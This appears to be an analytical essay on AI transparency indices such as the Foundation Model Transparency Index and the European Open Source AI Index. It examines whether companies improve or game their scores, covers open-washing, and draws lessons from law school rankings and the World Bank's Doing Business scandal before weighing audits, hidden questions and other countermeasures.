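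Participation fell from 74 to 30 per cent for two reasons. Of the 14 developers that wrote reports in 2024, the team contacted at least 11 again in 2025. Seven of them wrote another report, a rate of about 64 per cent, while Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI did not. The team also contacted about a dozen companies that had not written a report in 2024, and none of them wrote one in 2025. Anthropic and DeepSeek declined to write reports but still responded to their draft scores.

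### Did the FMTI change companies or train them?

According to its website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures transparency in order to increase it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the index gives companies concrete targets and helps employees who are pressing for disclosure. On this view, the index would fail if companies ignored their scores.

The 2024 edition is the best evidence that scoring companies gets them to disclose more. Developers published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and this information accounted for roughly half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Some of it was substantial, such as the amount of computing power used in training, but some was less so, such as several companies' clarification that they used no human labour to create training data.

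Security is another example. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models' weights from theft. It found that by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI now describe their measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of those disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

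Bommasani and colleagues also draw on research into earlier ratings. Kogen (2022) studied the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights Index, which rated 26 technology companies on privacy and free expression. After reading internal documents and interviewing representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, Kogen concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested three face recognition systems a year after an audit had exposed large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. The differences had shrunk considerably. Two systems that the first audit had not covered, which serve as a rough control group, still had large differences. Five systems is a small sample, but the comparison makes it harder to argue that the whole industry was improving anyway.

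Critics at EleutherAI called the FMTI "pay-to-win" because large companies can gain points through paperwork while small developers fall behind. They pointed out that a company could score 82 by copying what others already did. They also objected to the question on detecting AI-generated content, because no reliable method existed for text in 2023 and the question would encourage developers to oversell a bad one. The 2025 edition still has an indicator on detection.

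So far, large companies have had little advantage over start-ups. In the published 2025 totals, the six established firms average 41.0 points and the seven start-ups 40.4. (Wan and colleagues give 46.4 and 35.6, but they list xAI as an established firm, and the totals yield 46.4 only if it counts as a start-up.) Without IBM, the established firms average 30.2. Google and Amazon are more than 20 points behind AI21 Labs, so money alone does not secure a high score.

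The copying argument is also weak. In 2025, a company that matched the best rival on each indicator would score 97 or 98, but to do so it would have to release its weights and training code and name the sources of its licensed data. A documentation team can't authorize any of those steps. The critics' argument about effort is stronger, because companies gained many points after seeing their draft scores.

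A high score is worth something to a company. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises the score of 95 and the 23-point lead over the next model. Yet IBM was also the only company to release code for training and running its model, which takes more work than writing a good paragraph. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes publishing information about the later Granite 4.0 models and their datasets in a machine-readable format, for which the FMTI gives no extra credit. IBM seems to have made real disclosures and presented them in the way most likely to earn points.

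### A test for gaming

To distinguish improvement from gaming, the compilers could write a second set of questions on the same topics and keep it secret until the companies have submitted their reports. They would then score both sets from public documents, for the current year and for the year before. They would do the same for some similar companies that the index does not rate. If $\Delta P$ is the average change on the published questions and $\Delta H$ the average change on the hidden ones, both in percentage points, the carry-over is

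$$r = \frac{\Delta H_{\text{rated}} - \Delta H_{\text{unrated}}}{\Delta P_{\text{rated}} - \Delta P_{\text{unrated}}}$$

Subtracting the unrated companies removes any change that would have happened without the index. Suppose the rated companies gain 20 points on the published questions and the unrated ones gain 5 on both sets. The result then depends on how the rated companies do on the hidden questions:

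| Gain on hidden questions | Carry-over $r$ | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.6 | Companies have become more open in general |
| 5 | 0 | Companies have answered only what the index asks |
| 2 | −0.2 | The index has drawn effort away from other disclosures |

A carry-over of zero doesn't prove gaming, because a company may have given honest and useful answers to only the questions it was asked. The compilers would therefore also need to have independent readers try to use the new answers. The readers might try to estimate a model's energy use or find out whether a particular publisher's work was in the training data. If they can do no more than they could a year earlier, the new points don't reflect any useful gain in transparency.

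With a dozen rated companies, $r$ would be very imprecise, and it is meaningless if the published scores have hardly moved. The six FMTI indicators that require companies to make something public already allow a rough version without secret questions. If the average total rose by 15 points in the next edition while scores on these six stayed the same, a likely explanation would be that companies had improved their wording.

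### Open-washing and the value of the label

Companies will try harder to game a rating if it brings legal benefits. The EU's AI Act partly exempts developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), these developers don't have to supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or to the authorities on request. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) notes that the exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk.

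Under the EU AI Act, a developer that qualifies as open has fewer duties to document its model, an awkward incentive for anyone who treats openness and transparency as the same thing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that the exemption gives developers lighter regulation in return for contributing something valuable to the public. But the Act doesn't define exactly what counts as a free and open-source licence for a model, so a company could claim the exemption while withholding parts of the technology or its documentation, or while limiting access through sign-up forms and restrictive terms.

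Public funding could have a similar effect if funders tied it to openness classes such as those of the Model Openness Framework. A grant that required Class II would give a developer who lacked only one required file a strong reason to add it, but would give a developer already in that class no reason to release more. Since the framework lets developers classify themselves, funders would also have to check their claims.

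The European Open Source AI Index has collected several cases of open-washing, including one about Lumo, the assistant from the privacy company Proton. Proton advertised Lumo's code as fully open source and ticked the same box for DeepSeek, whose source code is mostly unknown. When Dingemanse (2025) objected, Proton replied that Lumo isn't a model but a service that uses open models, including an OLMo model. Dingemanse found open code only for the mobile and web apps, and compared calling Lumo open source to calling Windows open source because one of its programs is. Proton had not published the instructions it gives the models or its method for choosing which model answers a question.

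Proton has a point that a service is different from a model, but its customers were using the service, and Proton had called that service open source. A year later, Lumo was still last in the index, so the criticism does not appear to have led to any new disclosures. Mistral, by contrast, responded to earlier criticism by changing "open source" to the more accurate "open weights", though this did not make its models any more open.

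A low rank alone doesn't identify open-washing, because the rank doesn't depend on what the developer claimed. According to the index, Google misleadingly marketed BERT, a 2018 language model, as open source, and the German Teuken models fall short of their makers' claims. Yet BERT ranks 31st of 123 systems and Teuken 23rd, well above Mistral Large 3 in 96th place. To measure open-washing, a compiler has to record both what the developer claimed and what it released.

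### What rankings did to law schools

The most detailed study of how organisations react to a ranking is about American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, administrators and teachers about the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking, and published their main findings in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). They use "reactivity" to mean people changing their behaviour because someone is measuring it.

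They describe two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. The prophecy worked through a reputation survey that made up part of a school's score, because respondents who knew little about a school could fall back on its earlier rank. Commensuration means measuring different qualities on a single scale, which made tiny differences between schools look important and hid whatever the formula left out.

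To raise their rankings, schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores and brochures for reputation survey respondents. Some admitted applicants with lower scores as part-time students, whom the ranking formula did not count. Some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates, which raised their employment rate. Similarly, an AI company could release one small model, with all its data and code, for raters to score while keeping its main products closed.

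Law schools have also tried refusing to take part. Yale and Harvard announced in 2022 that they would stop supplying data, and many others followed. U.S. News kept ranking them from public sources and changed its method to rely more on those sources. Refusing achieves little if raters can find enough evidence on their own, but for many upstream facts about AI models they need the developer's help.

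### The rise and fall of Doing Business

Many governments came to treat Doing Business, the World Bank's ranking of business regulation first published in 2003, as a target. India, for example, set out to reach the top 50 and rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. India's score covered only Mumbai and Delhi, so reforms that helped businesses elsewhere did not count.

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021) describes how people inside the World Bank compromised the ranking. Machen, Jones and colleagues, lawyers hired by the Bank, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

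In 2017 the Bank was trying to raise capital from its member countries, including China, whose officials had complained about their country's rank. A draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, seven places lower than the year before, because it had improved less than the countries ranked near it. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to test adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that for political reasons. Another idea was to count only the higher-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have helped other countries too.

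The team's leaders then looked for answers they could change with some justification and without affecting anyone else. They found three, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes. The changes added nearly a point to China's score. Scores in that part of the ranking were close together, so these few disputable judgements were enough to move China up seven places, back to 78th, in the published report.

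The 2020 edition had similar problems. Saudi Arabia, a large buyer of the Bank's advice, overtook Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries after the team changed two of its data points. Azerbaijan dropped off that list after Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business, had three of its reforms excluded and brought forward a change of method that lowered its score. The team had checked and confirmed most of those reforms, but Djankov told the investigators that excluding them was right because the Azerbaijani government had influenced the people who supplied the data.

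The investigators found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes and did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. In a statement to Devex, reported in *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, Georgieva rejected the findings about her role. She was leading the International Monetary Fund by October 2021, when its board reviewed the matter and said it had full confidence in her.

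Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, after Djankov had left. Machen and colleagues attribute the delay to fear of retaliation and a lack of written rules for staff to cite. They also describe a conflict of interest, in that the Bank sold governments advice on how to improve in its own ranking, and a rise in the ranking made the advice look effective. The Bank announced on 16 September 2021 that it was discontinuing Doing Business (World Bank, 2021), and it has since provided corrected historical data.

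The investigators recommended written procedures, senior approval for changes of method, outside audits, keeping the draft ranks within the team, and publishing the underlying data. The Bank's successor project, Business Ready (B-READY), published its first edition in 2024, covering 50 economies. It has a public manual, releases its detailed data and the means to reproduce the scores, and both surveys companies and consults experts. It scores each economy separately on regulations, public services and efficiency in practice, without an overall rank.

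Without an overall rank, governments have no single position to lobby for, although they can still try to improve any of the three scores. The Bank also gave up much of the attention that had made Doing Business influential. That seems a reasonable trade for an institution whose members include the countries it rates. A university team or a small non-profit depends less on the companies it rates and needs the attention more, so it can more easily defend keeping a total score.

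### Countermeasures and what they cost

Raters can check released files instead of relying on statements. They can download a model and run it, read the licence, count the tokens in a dataset, and try the training code on a small scale. This would work well for the Artificial Analysis index, where five of the six components concern files or their licences. Such checks take storage, computing power and skilled staff, and they can't verify facts that leave no public trace. On the FMTI, raters could directly check only the six indicators on public artefacts. An index limited to such checks would be reliable but would leave out energy use and data workers' pay.

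Raters need audits to check such facts. If they pick 10 of a company's 100 answers at random and 5 of the 100 are false, the chance of picking at least one false answer is 42 per cent. With 20 answers it is 68 per cent. Checking 20 answers from each of 13 companies means 260 checks, which isn't many compared with the 2,600 individual scores the FMTI team assigned in 2025. But an auditor who picks a false answer may not be able to show that it's false. Checking a figure for computing power, for example, may require invoices or internal logs, which companies would probably show only under a confidentiality agreement.

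Audits deter false claims only if being caught costs more than a company can gain. Suppose a false answer earns one point, and auditors check it with probability $a$ and expose it with probability $d$ if they do. If an exposed company loses the point and a further penalty of $F$ points, lying doesn't pay when

$$F > \frac{1 - ad}{ad}$$

If auditors check a fifth of the answers and always expose a false one, the penalty has to be more than 4 points to deter false answers. If they expose only half of the false answers they check, it has to be more than 9. Penalties that large would punish honest mistakes severely unless companies could correct them first. They would also give companies another reason not to write a report, so raters would have to use public evidence to score companies that refuse.

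Rotating or undisclosed indicators make it harder to write to the rubric. Suppose the compilers keep 80 indicators fixed and draw the other 20 each year from a large pool, half of which a company satisfies. The luck of the draw alone gives its score a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

and the change from one year to the next a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. That is more than the gap between Google and Amazon, so the compilers should report the rotating part separately and use only the fixed part for trends. Secret questions have a further cost for this kind of index. They conflict with the aim of giving companies clear targets, and a transparency index that hides its criteria invites an obvious complaint. Publishing the questions and every answer as soon as scoring ends would deal with most of that complaint, though the compilers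 would then need new secret questions for the next edition.

Independent funding protects raters from commercial pressure, but it doesn't stop companies from gaming the rubric. The European Open Source AI Index lists a university research centre and the Dutch Research Council as its supporters, neither of which sells AI models. Grants run out, though, and a small team can't recheck 120 systems every month. The 2025 FMTI alone took its team a year. A company with paying customers may be able to update its ratings much faster. If those customers include the developers it rates, it should name them publicly and keep the people who sell to them out of the scoring, as the World Bank failed to do.
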